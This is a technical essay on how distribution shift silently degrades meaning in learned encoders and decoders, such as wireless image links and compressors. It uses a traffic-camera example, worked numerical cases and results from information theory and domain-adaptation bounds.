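# How Distribution Shift Silently Degrades Meaning in Learned Encoders and Decoders

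## Learned encoders and decoders, distribution shift and silent failure

A learned encoder is a model that maps an input to a compact internal code, and a learned decoder maps that code to something usable, such as an image, a text or a decision. Engineers use such pairs to send pictures over radio links, compress images, reconstruct medical scans and transcribe speech. Both models learn their behaviour from training examples rather than following a specification. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced those examples and the conditions in which the pair operates. Under a shift, the output may get visibly worse, but it may also stay sharp and well formed while its content becomes wrong.

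For example, a camera might watch a road junction. An encoder in the camera turns each frame into a short list of numbers, called the latent. A transmitter sends the latent over a noisy radio channel, and a decoder in a control room rebuilds the picture for an operator, who needs to see whether anyone is standing in the road.

*Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz, 2018) describes a prototype of such a link. Its encoder f maps an image x of n values to a latent z of k complex numbers, which go straight onto the radio carrier. In several of its tests, k was a twelfth or a sixth of n. The simplest channel adds random noise w, so the receiver gets ẑ = z + w, and the decoder g turns ẑ into a reconstruction x̂. The link has no separate compression format and no explicit error-correcting code. *Distributed Image Transmission using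 Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2022) extends the design to two cameras with overlapping views. Each camera has a light encoder, and they share one powerful central decoder.

### Training on an average

Designers train the two networks together. An image passes through the encoder, a simulated channel and the decoder, a distance d(x, x̂) measures the damage, and the training procedure adjusts both networks to reduce it. The aim is the pair f, g with the smallest value of

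E_P[ d(x, g(f(x) + w)) ],

the expected damage when images and noise come from the training distribution P. Nobody knows P in full, so Bourtsoulatze and colleagues estimated the expectation from a sample. In their first experiments this meant 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, random draws of channel noise, and the mean squared pixel difference as the distance.

The average error can be small even when the decoder fails on every frame of a particular kind. Suppose that one training frame in a thousand shows snow and that the decoder loses the pedestrian in every snowy frame. The link is then right 99.9% of the time under P, but wrong throughout a week of snow. If the training set has no snow, snow has no weight in the average, and the decoder could do anything on snowy frames and still get a perfect training score. More generally, *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and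 Feature Views* (2017) explains that a model of limited complexity that does well in training will probably do well on new data from the same distribution. That guarantee lapses once the distributions differ. The usual repair is to add a term for the shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) bounds the error in operation by the error under training conditions together with a measure of the shift, so the bound is of little use to someone who has not measured the shift.

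More varied training data helps, but only up to a point. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) analyses a single decoder that serves several domains, such as day and night. On average, even the best shared decoder has a higher loss than decoders fitted to each domain. The difference equals the information that knowing the domain adds about the right answer once the latent is known, and it is zero only when each latent calls for the same answer in every domain. If the same latent stands for a wet patch by day and a dark coat by night, a shared decoder has to compromise between the two.

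### What can shift

Let x be a frame, y what the operator needs to know from it (whether a pedestrian, a cyclist or nobody is on the crossing), P the training distribution and Q the distribution in operation. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using different names for the same idea and sometimes the same name for different ideas. They proposed "dataset shift" for any case where P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y), and divided it as follows.

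In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y|x) = Q(y|x). The city moves the camera to a junction with cobbles and tram wires. The frames look different, but the correct label for a frame that shows a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same (P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y)). For example, after a cycle lane opens, cyclists go from rare to common but look much as they did before. This can do harm even though every frame is familiar. In one of the paper's examples, two equally common classes give measurements centred on −1.5 and +1.5, so the best dividing line is at 0. If the second class rises to 80%, the best line moves to about −0.23 (taking the stated spread of 0.5 as a variance), but the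 trained classifier still divides them at 0.

In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but their relation to the label changes, so P(x) = Q(x) while P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x). For example, if the city turns a no-stopping strip into a bus bay, a stationary bus there changes from an incident to normal traffic. Concept shift cannot occur if the link's only task is to reproduce the frame, because the frame is then its own label. It becomes possible when the task includes answering an operator's question about the frame.

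Moreno-Torres and colleagues restrict covariate shift to problems where x causes y, and label shift to problems where y causes x. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the causal direction more loosely, as a guide to which assumption is natural. The looser reading suits the camera example, because a pedestrian causes the pixels but the background can still change on its own.

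Real shifts are often mixtures. The textbook mentions traffic-camera lenses that degrade with wear. A worn lens changes both the frames and what a given blurred frame is evidence of, so P(x) and P(y|x) can both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such double changes aside because they considered them rarer than the pure types and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim of rarity looks doubtful for equipment that spends years outdoors.

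An engineer cannot always tell which type of shift has occurred, because the control room stores plenty of frames but hardly any verified labels. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) holds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. In the textbook's more extreme example, every "cat" becomes a "dog" while the pictures stay the same, and no one could detect the change without new labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) adds that concept shift is not always well defined. If an input never occurs in the training distribution, P(y|x) has no value to compare with Q(y|x), so whether the concept has changed there is an ill-posed question.

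Encoder-decoder pairs can fail in two other ways. One is channel mismatch, in which the scenes stay the same but the noise or distortion between encoder and decoder changes, so that P(ẑ|z) ≠ Q(ẑ|z). Designers train the pair at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, usually expressed in decibels. A new building or a competing transmitter can later change the SNR. Bourtsoulatze and colleagues trained at one SNR and tested at many. A conventional digital link has a cliff, a critical SNR below which the picture collapses, whereas their learned link lost quality gradually. Gradual loss is better for viewers, but it removes the collapse that would have alerted them to the problem.

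The encoder and decoder can also come from different versions of the model. If the encoder is from version A and the decoder from version B, the operator sees g_B(f_A(x) + w), even though the scene and channel are exactly as in training and each model works well with its own partner. The mismatch matters because a number in the latent has only the meaning that a particular encoder and decoder learned together in joint training. Han, Hu and Schotten (2026) name two ordinary causes in *Generative Semantic HARQ*: an update that reaches one side before the other, and different hardware at the two ends, with the full model on one and a slimmed-down variant on the other. For a controlled test, they paired a text codec's encoder saved after the 49th pass through the training data with its decoder saved after the 50th.

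For lossless text compression, *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) defines exactly what it means to tolerate such a mismatch: decoding must return the original text for every text and every pair of models within a given distance of each other. There is no equally simple test for the camera, because x̂ differs from x even when the system is working well.

### When a case counts as semantic degradation

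A distribution shift may do no harm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Aware Adaptive Semantic Codec Update Strategy for Dynamic Semantic Communications*, compared the drift in an image codec's latents with the loss in picture quality. At low drift, quality fell slowly, and for some samples it rose a little. Past a threshold, it fell faster. Their fitted curve accounted for about half the variation on test data (R² = 0.51), so the size of a shift is a rough guide to the damage. The same is true when an encoder and decoder are mismatched. *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024) points out that a decoder can tolerate some misalignment, and that one can judge the misalignment by what the decoder produces from the two latents instead of by the distance between them.

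Semantic degradation is therefore a property of the output. It is the loss or change of content that the user or the downstream task needs, whatever happens to the form. To apply this definition, an evaluator lists in advance the questions the user needs the picture to answer and the tolerance on each answer. For example, "How many people are on the crossing?" might require an exact answer. The evaluator then answers the questions from the original frame and again from the reconstruction. If the answers differ by more than the tolerance, the output is semantically degraded. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026), which studies models that describe pictures in words, counts hallucinations, critical omissions and misinterpretations separately. At the junction, these would be an added pedestrian, a missing pedestrian, and a cyclist reconstructed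 as a motorcyclist, respectively. A car in the wrong shade of blue does not count as semantic degradation unless the operator is looking for a blue car.

Wang and colleagues calculate relative loss over a period as (A − B)/A, where A is average performance under training conditions and B is average performance in operation. If the operator's question gets the right answer in 98% of frames under training conditions and in 91% after the shift, the loss is about 7%. Their experiments use a pixel-accuracy score for A and B, which measures form. They note that task accuracy or semantic similarity can replace it, and the formula then measures semantic degradation.

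The questions have to come first because there is no universal scale of meaning. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which uses an encoder for urban traffic images as its example, identifies two possible solutions. The parties can agree on success criteria in advance for each application, or they can use a common reference for meaning, which remains an open research problem. Automatic semantic similarity scores can conflict on the same output, and can change when someone updates the model that computes them.

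### When a failure is silent

A silent failure is one during which every check that the system routinely runs still passes. This definition also needs a list, in this case of the routine checks. For the junction, the list might contain the checksum on each data packet, the signal-strength reading, the decoder's confidence score, and a standing instruction to the operator to report unreadable pictures. If a pedestrian is missing from a clean frame and all four checks pass, the failure is silent. A frame that dissolves into coloured blocks is also a failure, but not a silent one, because the operator is instructed to report it. If an auditor finds the missing pedestrian a month later, the failure still counts as silent because no routine check caught it when it mattered.

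*When Shallow Wins* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, formalizes the same idea by counting a wrong answer as a silent failure if its internal consistency score is at least 0.65. The silent failure rate is the share of all answers that are silent failures. Comparisons of these rates need to account for the threshold, since raising it can lower the rate with no change to the model.

Writers use "silent failure" in different senses. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a working language-model agent system, counts cases where an error signal existed but never reached a human in a form they could act on. A warning in a log file that nobody opens would qualify. It would not qualify under the stricter definition, because a check did fail, and the remedy is to deliver the warning. A strictly silent failure produces no warning, so someone has to devise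 a new check.

Silent failure also differs from hallucination, which is plausible output content with no basis in the input. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) separates what a model produces from whether the process gave any detectable signal beforehand. For example, a model may invent a pedestrian with a confidence score low enough to trigger an alarm, or it may omit a real pedestrian without any warning.

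### Attacks and ordinary random error

*Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats to semantic communication, the branch of radio engineering that sends task-relevant content in place of exact bits. An attacker may craft an input that leads the encoder to a misleading latent, or poison the data for the next update. Transmission stays normal, as it does when deployment differs a little from training. Because attacks and ordinary drift can have identical symptoms, they have to be distinguished by whether someone chose the conditions in order to cause the error. They are also statistically similar, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversarial classification among the settings in which dataset shift arises. Still, results on attacks are a poor guide to how often ordinary drift does harm, because attackers deliberately search for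 the worst input.

Ordinary random error is the error that the link makes at its usual rate under training conditions. For example, a burst of noise spoils one frame but not the next. Han and colleagues distinguish distortion of the latent that averages to zero and varies with each transmission, such as rounding error or leftover channel noise, from distortion that consistently shifts the latent in one direction. Sending the same latent five times and averaging the results reduces the random distortion but not the consistent shift. This suggests resending the frame as a practical test. If the same pedestrian is missing every time, random error is an unlikely explanation.

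However, a repeated error does not always come from a shift. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) had coding agents attempt each task five times and found that the wrong patches from a given model were nearly identical, which it attributes to a fixed misreading of the task. The test can also miss a real shift. A fall in SNR adds more zero-mean noise, so the errors scatter just as ordinary ones do. The shift then appears only as an error rate above the training-time baseline, which cannot be detected from a single frame.

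## How a small mismatch becomes a repeated error

A noisy channel loses part of the input, and the decoder fills the gap with whatever was typical in training. If the typical input changes, the decoder still fills gaps with the old one, which can cause errors that don't average out.

### Constructed example 1: pull toward the training mean

Suppose a link sends a single number x for each frame, say the brightness of the scene on a standardised scale. In training, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The channel adds noise w with variance 0.25, so the SNR is 4 and the receiver gets y = x + w. The decoder with the smallest mean squared error outputs the expected value of x given y, which is

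x̂ = y × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8y.

The factor is below 1 because an unusually large y probably owes some of its size to noise. The error on a frame is therefore

x̂ − x = −0.2x + 0.8w.

Under training conditions this averages to zero, and its mean square is 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.20.

Now the city installs brighter street lamps, and the mean of x moves to 1 while everything else stays the same. The average error becomes −0.2. The errors scatter around that value as widely as before, so the mean squared error is 0.20 + 0.2² = 0.24. The typical size of an error rises from 0.45 to 0.49, which few people would notice.

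The best decoder for the new conditions is 0.8y + 0.2. The old decoder's estimate is exactly 0.2 lower for every y, so all its estimates have the same bias relative to the best decoder. Suppose the control room averages 100 frames to track the junction's brightness. Under training conditions, the mean squared error of that average is 0.20/100 = 0.002. After the shift, it is 0.002 + 0.04 = 0.042, which is 21 times as much, and averaging more frames cannot bring it below 0.04.

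Even under training conditions, the decoder makes bright frames slightly too dark and dark frames slightly too bright, but these errors cancel over many frames. After the shift, about 84% of frames are brighter than the old mean, so the decoder makes most frames too dark and the errors no longer cancel.

If the mean moves by m instead of 1, the bias is −0.2m and the mean squared error is 0.20 + 0.04m². For m = 0.1, the bias is −0.02, but the mean squared error rises only from 0.20 to 0.2004. Squared error is therefore a poor way to detect a small shift early, because its increase is proportional to m² while the bias is proportional to m. The bias also depends on the quality of the channel. At an SNR of s, its size is m/(1 + s), which is half the shift at an SNR of 1 and a hundredth of it at an SNR of 99.

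### The general cost of a mismatch

The standard measure of the distance between the two distributions in such problems is relative entropy,

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log( Q(x)/P(x) ) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over inputs met in operation, of the logarithm of the ratio between each input's probability now and its probability in training. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

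Verdú (2010), in *Mismatched estimation and relative entropy*, connected this quantity to the error of a decoder fitted to the wrong distribution. Let mse_P(γ) be the squared error, under operating conditions at SNR γ, of the best decoder for the training distribution P. Let mse_Q(γ) be the error of the best decoder for the operating distribution Q. For Gaussian noise,

∫₀^∞ [ mse_P(γ) − mse_Q(γ) ] dγ = 2 D(Q‖P).

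The excess error, summed over every SNR from zero upwards, is twice the relative entropy. (Verdú swaps the letters used here, with P for the true distribution, and so writes this quantity as 2D(P‖Q).)

This holds in Example 1. The bias at SNR γ is 1/(1 + γ), so the excess is 1/(1 + γ)², which is 0.04 at an SNR of 4, as before. The total area under that curve is 1. The relative entropy between two bell curves of variance 1 with means 1 apart is ½ nat, and twice that is also 1. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (Venkat and Weissman, 2011) gives the version for a finite SNR, where half the area up to that SNR equals the relative entropy between the received signals instead of the sources. Up to an SNR of 4 the area is 0.8, and half of it is 0.4. The received signals have variance 1.25 and means 1 apart, so their relative entropy is also 1/(2 × 1.25) =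 0.4.

The identity gives the total excess but not how it is spread across SNRs, so an engineer who knows D(Q‖P) still cannot determine the damage at the SNR where the link runs. In example 1, half of the excess lies below an SNR of 1. The identity also compares decoders that are ideal for their distribution at each SNR, and a trained network only approximates such a decoder.

The same quantity appears when a system compresses the latent before sending it. An entropy coder saves space by giving frequent symbols short codewords. Ideally, a symbol with training probability P(x) gets −log₂ P(x) bits, and the average length in operation is then

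H(Q) + D(Q‖P),

where H(Q) is the shortest average that any coder could reach and D(Q‖P), now in bits, is the penalty for the wrong frequencies. For instance, let four symbols have training probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, so that their codewords take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The average is 1.75 bits. If the probabilities in operation become ⅛, ⅛, ¼ and ½, the average rises to 2.625 bits although a refitted coder would still need only 1.75. The difference, 0.875 bits, is exactly D(Q‖P).

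Gray and Linder (2003), in *Mismatch in High-Rate Entropy-Constrained Vector Quantization*, extend the result from lossless to lossy coding. If a variable-rate code is nearly optimal for one density at high rates but is used on data from another, the loss of performance is again the relative entropy. Their theorem requires the ratio of the two densities to stay bounded. The ratio of two shifted bell curves is unbounded, so the theorem does not strictly cover example 1.

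Coding loss and estimation error measure the same mismatch. Aharoni and Pfister (2026), in *Conservation Laws for Diffusion Models*, show for discrete symbols in Gaussian noise that the full code length, H(Q) + D(Q‖P) in nats, equals half the mismatched squared error summed over all SNRs. In practice, though, the two differ greatly. Wrong frequencies in an entropy coder add bits but leave the content intact, because the decoder still recovers every symbol. The content suffers only if the link carries a fixed number of bits and the extra ones leave fewer for the picture.

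The number of bits sent is also an unreliable sign of mismatch. If fog settles on the junction and every symbol becomes the first of the four, the average length falls from 1.75 bits to 1. A refitted coder would need no bits, so the penalty has risen to a full bit per symbol even though traffic on the link has dropped.

### Constructed example 2: the erased feature

In the first example, the decoder received the relevant content but decoded it incorrectly. An encoder can also remove relevant content before it reaches the channel.

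Suppose each frame has two independent features with mean zero: overall brightness, with variance 4, and the brightness of one signal lamp, with variance 0.04. The latent has room for only one. Leaving out the lamp adds 0.04 to the mean squared error, while leaving out overall brightness adds 4, so training favours an encoder that keeps only overall brightness. The decoder fills in the lamp's brightness with its training mean, zero. This loses 0.04/4.04, or 1.0%, of the signal's energy (its mean square).

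In operation, 10% of frames show a faulty lamp, regardless of overall brightness, and each fault shifts the second feature by 0.5. The mean square of that feature becomes 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.065, and the lost share is 0.065/4.065, or 1.6%. The operator sees a normal lamp in every frame, even when the lamp is faulty, because the decoder can only produce a normal lamp.

A fault of 0.5 is large at the source, where the second feature has a standard deviation of only 0.2. A simple threshold at 0.25 in the camera would catch about 89% of faulty frames, with false alarms on about 11% of normal ones. Monitoring the latents would not reveal the fault, because the latent depends only on the first feature, whose distribution has not changed.

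The squared error rises by more than 60%, from 0.04 to 0.065, but the control room can't measure this because it doesn't have the original frames. Retraining on the new frames with the same loss would not help much, because the second feature still reduces the squared error far less than the first. The encoder is doing what its loss function rewards, and the mistake is the choice of loss, which weights a faulty lamp by how much it changes the pixels.

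Lahoud and Khawam (2025), in *Semantic Communication with Distribution Learning through Sequential Observations*, prove a general form of this. Their model has N possible meanings with frequencies p. A matrix U describes how the encoder turns meanings into messages, and a matrix C describes how the channel garbles messages, so the receiver sees symbols with frequencies CUp. The receiver can recover p if and only if CU has rank N, which requires that no meaning's pattern of received symbols be a linear combination of the others'. If a deterministic encoder sends two meanings as the same message, this condition fails for every possible channel. The receiver can learn the combined frequency of the two meanings but not the frequency of each. For example, if "lamp working" and "lamp faulty" share a message, the receiver cannot detect a rise in faults from zero to 10%, however many frames arrive.

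A better radio does not help either. In *Knowledge-Driven Semantic Communication Enabled by the Geometry of Meaning*, Wheeler and Natarajan (2023) simulated a link with an encoder whose quality they could set to any level, and found that this quality set an upper limit on the end-to-end result.

### A bound on the error in operation

For decisions, the best-known general result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible answers. Let ε_P(h) be the error rate of classifier h under training conditions and ε_Q(h) its error rate in operation. If h belongs to a class H of possible classifiers, then

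ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the training and operating inputs differ, based on how often pairs of classifiers in H disagree on them. Each pair has one disagreement rate on training inputs and another on operating inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_P + ε_Q that a single classifier in H can achieve. A large λ means that no classifier in H does well under both training and operating conditions.

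We can prove the bound by comparing h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In operation, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher in operation than in training. In training, it is at most the sum of the two classifiers' error rates. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

With only m′ unlabelled inputs from each side, one has to estimate the divergence, which adds a further term

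4 √( (2V log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level and V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. This term alone can make the bound useless. With V = 10, 10,000 frames from each side and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.57, and tossing a coin has an error rate of 0.5. With V at one million, a modest figure for a deep network, about 670 million frames from each side would be needed to bring the term down to 1.

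Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the divergence reaches its maximum as soon as some pair of classifiers can separate training inputs from operating inputs by where they disagree. When the city moves the camera to a cobbled street, any network that can recognise cobbles can separate the inputs this way. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%, even if the pedestrian detector works as well as before. Finding the largest gap is also hard. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, note that an approximate search over neural networks gives a lower limit on the divergence, but an upper bound on the error requires an upper limit.

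Nobody can compute λ without labels from operation. According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), λ is zero if the same labelling rule holds in training and in operation, and H contains that rule. Checking these conditions also requires labels from operation.

In Example 2, λ accounts for the entire error. Suppose a classifier uses the latent to report whether the lamp is faulty. There were no faults in training, so it always answers "no fault" and has ε_P = 0. The latents have the same distribution in training and operation, so d(P, Q) = 0. Any classifier that sees only the latent does best by giving the same answer, which is wrong for 10% of frames in operation, so λ = 0.1. With unlimited data the bound gives ε_Q ≤ 0 + 0 + 0.1, which equals the actual error, but an engineer can measure only the first two terms, and both are zero.

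Breitholtz and Johansson also computed such guarantees, which their field rarely does. They listed 25 published bounds and recorded no original paper that had evaluated its own in full. They applied four approaches that looked workable to digit images and chest X-rays, mixing the data so that the correct labels stayed fixed and every operating input could also occur in training. All four bounds were above 1, too high to be informative. Some fell to informative values after the researchers used part of the training data to choose a better reference point for the calculation. The tightest of these required labels for the operating data. The best one without labels used the ratio Q(x)/P(x). The experiment assumed this ratio was known exactly, a favourable condition that I would not expect to hold for a street camera.

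Rosenfeld and Garg get tighter error bounds by searching for a simple rival classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the operating data. They assume that the true labels are no worse for h than the rival's labels, and they state that no one can bound the error under a shift without some assumption.

### Why deep models are sensitive

The two constructed examples use models with a handful of parameters, each the best possible for its training distribution. Deep networks can also go wrong because of how training selects one of many possible models.

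A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) defines it. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that networks tend to learn whatever features are easy to learn, such as background or texture, instead of the features that make up the object. Training favours this because it optimises average performance. Suppose a model must detect whether a pedestrian crossing is occupied. The outline of a person gives the right answer in 95% of training frames, and the crossing signal, which most people obey, gives it in 98%. A model that can use only one cue scores better with the signal. If the signal then breaks and the crossing is occupied half the time, accuracy falls to 50%, whereas the outline would still have given 95%. Training on more frames from the same junction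 with a working signal would only have strengthened the model's reliance on the signal.

Training can select the wrong feature, as it does with a shortcut, or it can leave the choice between features open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently in deployment. Suppose two features, u and v, are always equal in training, and the target equals both. Every model of the form αu + (1 − α)v is then perfect on the training distribution, so no test on held-out data from that distribution can distinguish between them. Two training runs with different random initializations might produce α = 0.9 and α = 0.1. If v later drifts by 1 while u and the target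 stay the same, the first model is off by 0.1 and the second by 0.9.

A learned decoder also depends on the latents of one particular encoder. Suppose the latent in example 2 keeps both features, and an update to the encoder rotates it by just under six degrees. The decoder still uses the old axes. The resulting error is 1.0% of the signal's energy, and overall brightness is almost unchanged, but a tenth of the brightness now leaks into the lamp's coordinate. Brightness has a standard deviation of 2, so the leak has a standard deviation of 0.2, as large as the lamp's own normal variation. Every scene two standard deviations brighter than average shifts the lamp's reading by about 0.4, close to the 0.5 of a real fault.

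Errors of this kind also grow when one learned stage feeds another. If ten stages each add the same error of size 1 in the same direction, the total is 10, whereas independent random errors of that typical size would partly cancel and total about 3.2. The error in Example 1 repeats in the same direction. If relays pass the brightness on and each multiplies what it receives by 0.8, a true average of 1 becomes 0.8 after the first link, 0.64 after the second and 0.51 after the third. Decoders that generate text one symbol at a time have a similar problem within a single output, since each symbol becomes part of the input for the next. Aharoni and Pfister mention that such sequential generation can amplify errors from a distribution shift over a long output.

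Some encodings amplify errors more than others. In Lahoud and Khawam's model, working back from received frequencies to the frequencies of meanings can multiply an error by as much as 1/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the encoder and channel together scale any difference between inputs. They grouped the standard CIFAR-10 images into 30 meanings and built three encodings by hand, with a perfect channel. For the encoding with the least overlap between meanings, 1/σ was about 1.4, and a receiver needed roughly 700 observations to estimate the frequencies to within 0.05. For the encoding with the most overlap, 1/σ was about 10, and the receiver needed more than 10,000. After 10,000 observations, the receiver identified 81% of meanings correctly with the least overlap and 22% with the most. Part of that difference probably comes from the overlap itself, which would cause mistakes even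 if the receiver knew the frequencies exactly.

### When a shift does no harm

A wrong expectation matters only as far as the decoder has to rely on it. In example 1, the decoder barely needs its prior when the channel is very clean, and the bias disappears. The extreme case is an erasure channel, which either delivers a symbol perfectly or reports that it is lost. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) calculates the expected excess loss from a wrong prior on this channel when the assumed erasure rate is correct. A single delivered symbol determines the answer, so the prior has no effect after that. The expected excess loss is proportional to D(Q‖P) and shrinks exponentially with the average number of symbols delivered. At an average of five, it is 0.7% of its value at an average of zero.

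A shift is also harmless if it affects only content that nobody needs, even when the mathematics is the same as in example 2. An encoder that discards the colour of the road surface will hide a resurfacing completely, but this does no harm if nobody needs to know the colour.

Finally, the new inputs may be easier to decode. If the decoder's average loss on input x is ℓ(x), and only the frequencies of inputs change, the error changes by the sum of (Q(x) − P(x)) ℓ(x) over all inputs. This sum is negative when the shift favours inputs that the decoder already handles well. In example 1, if the mean stays at 0 and the variance of the source falls from 1 to 0.5, the old decoder's squared error drops from 0.20 to 0.18. A decoder fitted to the new source would reach 0.167, so the mismatch still adds about 0.013 to the error.

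## Why the wrong output looks normal

In example 2 of the previous section, the operator saw a working lamp in every frame, with no visible sign that some lamps were faulty. Whether an error is visible depends on how the decoder fills the gaps in what it receives and on what the system measures.

### Realism and fidelity

Suppose noise has left a latent ambiguous. In training, nine in ten frames with this latent showed an empty crossing and one in ten showed a pedestrian. Let a pixel be 1 if it belongs to a pedestrian and 0 if it belongs to the road. The decoder that minimizes mean squared error outputs the average, 0.1, with a mean squared error of 0.09. This output looks like a faint, transparent pedestrian on the crossing. Real frames don't contain transparent pedestrians, so the operator may suspect a problem.

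A decoder trained for realism avoids ghosts. It could do this by drawing a solid pedestrian in one picture out of ten, chosen at random. Every picture would then look real, but the squared error would double to 0.18, because the decoder would add a nonexistent pedestrian in 9% of frames and omit a real one in another 9%.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. They define distortion as the average dissimilarity between original and reconstruction, and perceptual quality as the distance between the distribution of reconstructions and the distribution of natural images. At a distance of zero, even an ideal judge could only guess which images were real. This measure does not compare a reconstruction with its own original, so an algorithm that ignored its input and returned random photographs would have perfect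 perceptual quality. When the received signal does not determine the original, minimizing distortion does not in general give perfect perceptual quality. Near the limit of what is possible, an algorithm can improve either distortion or perceptual quality only by worsening the other, whichever distortion measure it uses.

For squared error, the price of perfect realism is at most a doubling of the smallest achievable error, or 3 decibels. The random pedestrians reach that limit, but the price can be much lower. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derived the exact curve, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives as

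D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})².

D* is the smallest squared error, P is the permitted distance from natural images, and P* is that distance for the decoder that achieves D*. The formula uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the difference between the standard deviations when two bell curves have the same mean. In example 1, under training conditions, D* is 0.20 and the decoder's estimates have variance 0.8 instead of 1, so P* = 1 − √0.8, or about 0.106. Perfect realism (P = 0) would raise the error only to 0.211.

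Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge small images. None was both highly accurate and highly realistic, and the most realistic had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times those of the most accurate. Accuracy and realism conflicted less under distortion measures that capture semantic similarity, so making an image more realistic may distort its meaning less than its pixels. There is still a tradeoff, because Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that distortion, perceptual difference and classification error cannot all be minimal at once.

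These theorems apply to a decoder used on the distribution it was designed for. Suppose a shift puts pedestrians in half of the frames with the ambiguous latent. The realistic decoder still draws a pedestrian in one picture out of ten, so it omits a real one in 45% of frames and invents one in 5%. Its pictures have the same distribution as before, so nobody could detect the errors by comparing them with training pictures. The squared error is also no longer limited to twice the achievable minimum. With pedestrians in 90% of these frames, it would be 0.82, about nine times the achievable 0.09.

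Choosing the most probable image also avoids ghosts, but it can erase content. Blau and Michaeli tried this on noisy images of handwritten digits, using a collection with one blank image for every ten digits. As the noise increased, the method returned more blanks.

The risk grows as less of the input reaches the decoder. In *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) describe links that send a compact conditioning signal and have a generative model build the rest of the picture. When more of the input survives, a decoder may reproduce even unfamiliar scenes well. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) found that image denoisers sometimes rebuild unfamiliar images with a smaller error than familiar ones. They split the difference in expected error into a penalty for having learned the wrong distribution, which is never negative,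 and a measure of how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise, even for an ideal denoiser fitted to them. This second part is negative for simple images and, if they are simple enough, outweighs the penalty. A small reconstruction error therefore does not show that an input is familiar.

### Confidence and likelihood

A natural safeguard is to reject outputs with low confidence. A typical classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities:

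confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j).

Only the gaps between scores matter. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed how networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero, can be confident about inputs unlike any they were trained on. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes its scores by a linear formula within each. Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. The gap between the top score and the others then grows linearly with the multiplier, and confidence approaches 100%. Under a mild condition on the network, this happens for almost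 every starting input.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to a camera, whose pixel values have a maximum. The experiments are more relevant. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.800 on pictures of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Training the network to give low confidence near noise images reduced its confidence on house numbers to 0.263. Its confidence stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects. A fix that works on inputs very different from the training data can therefore fail on similar ones, which are the usual case when a camera's surroundings change a little.

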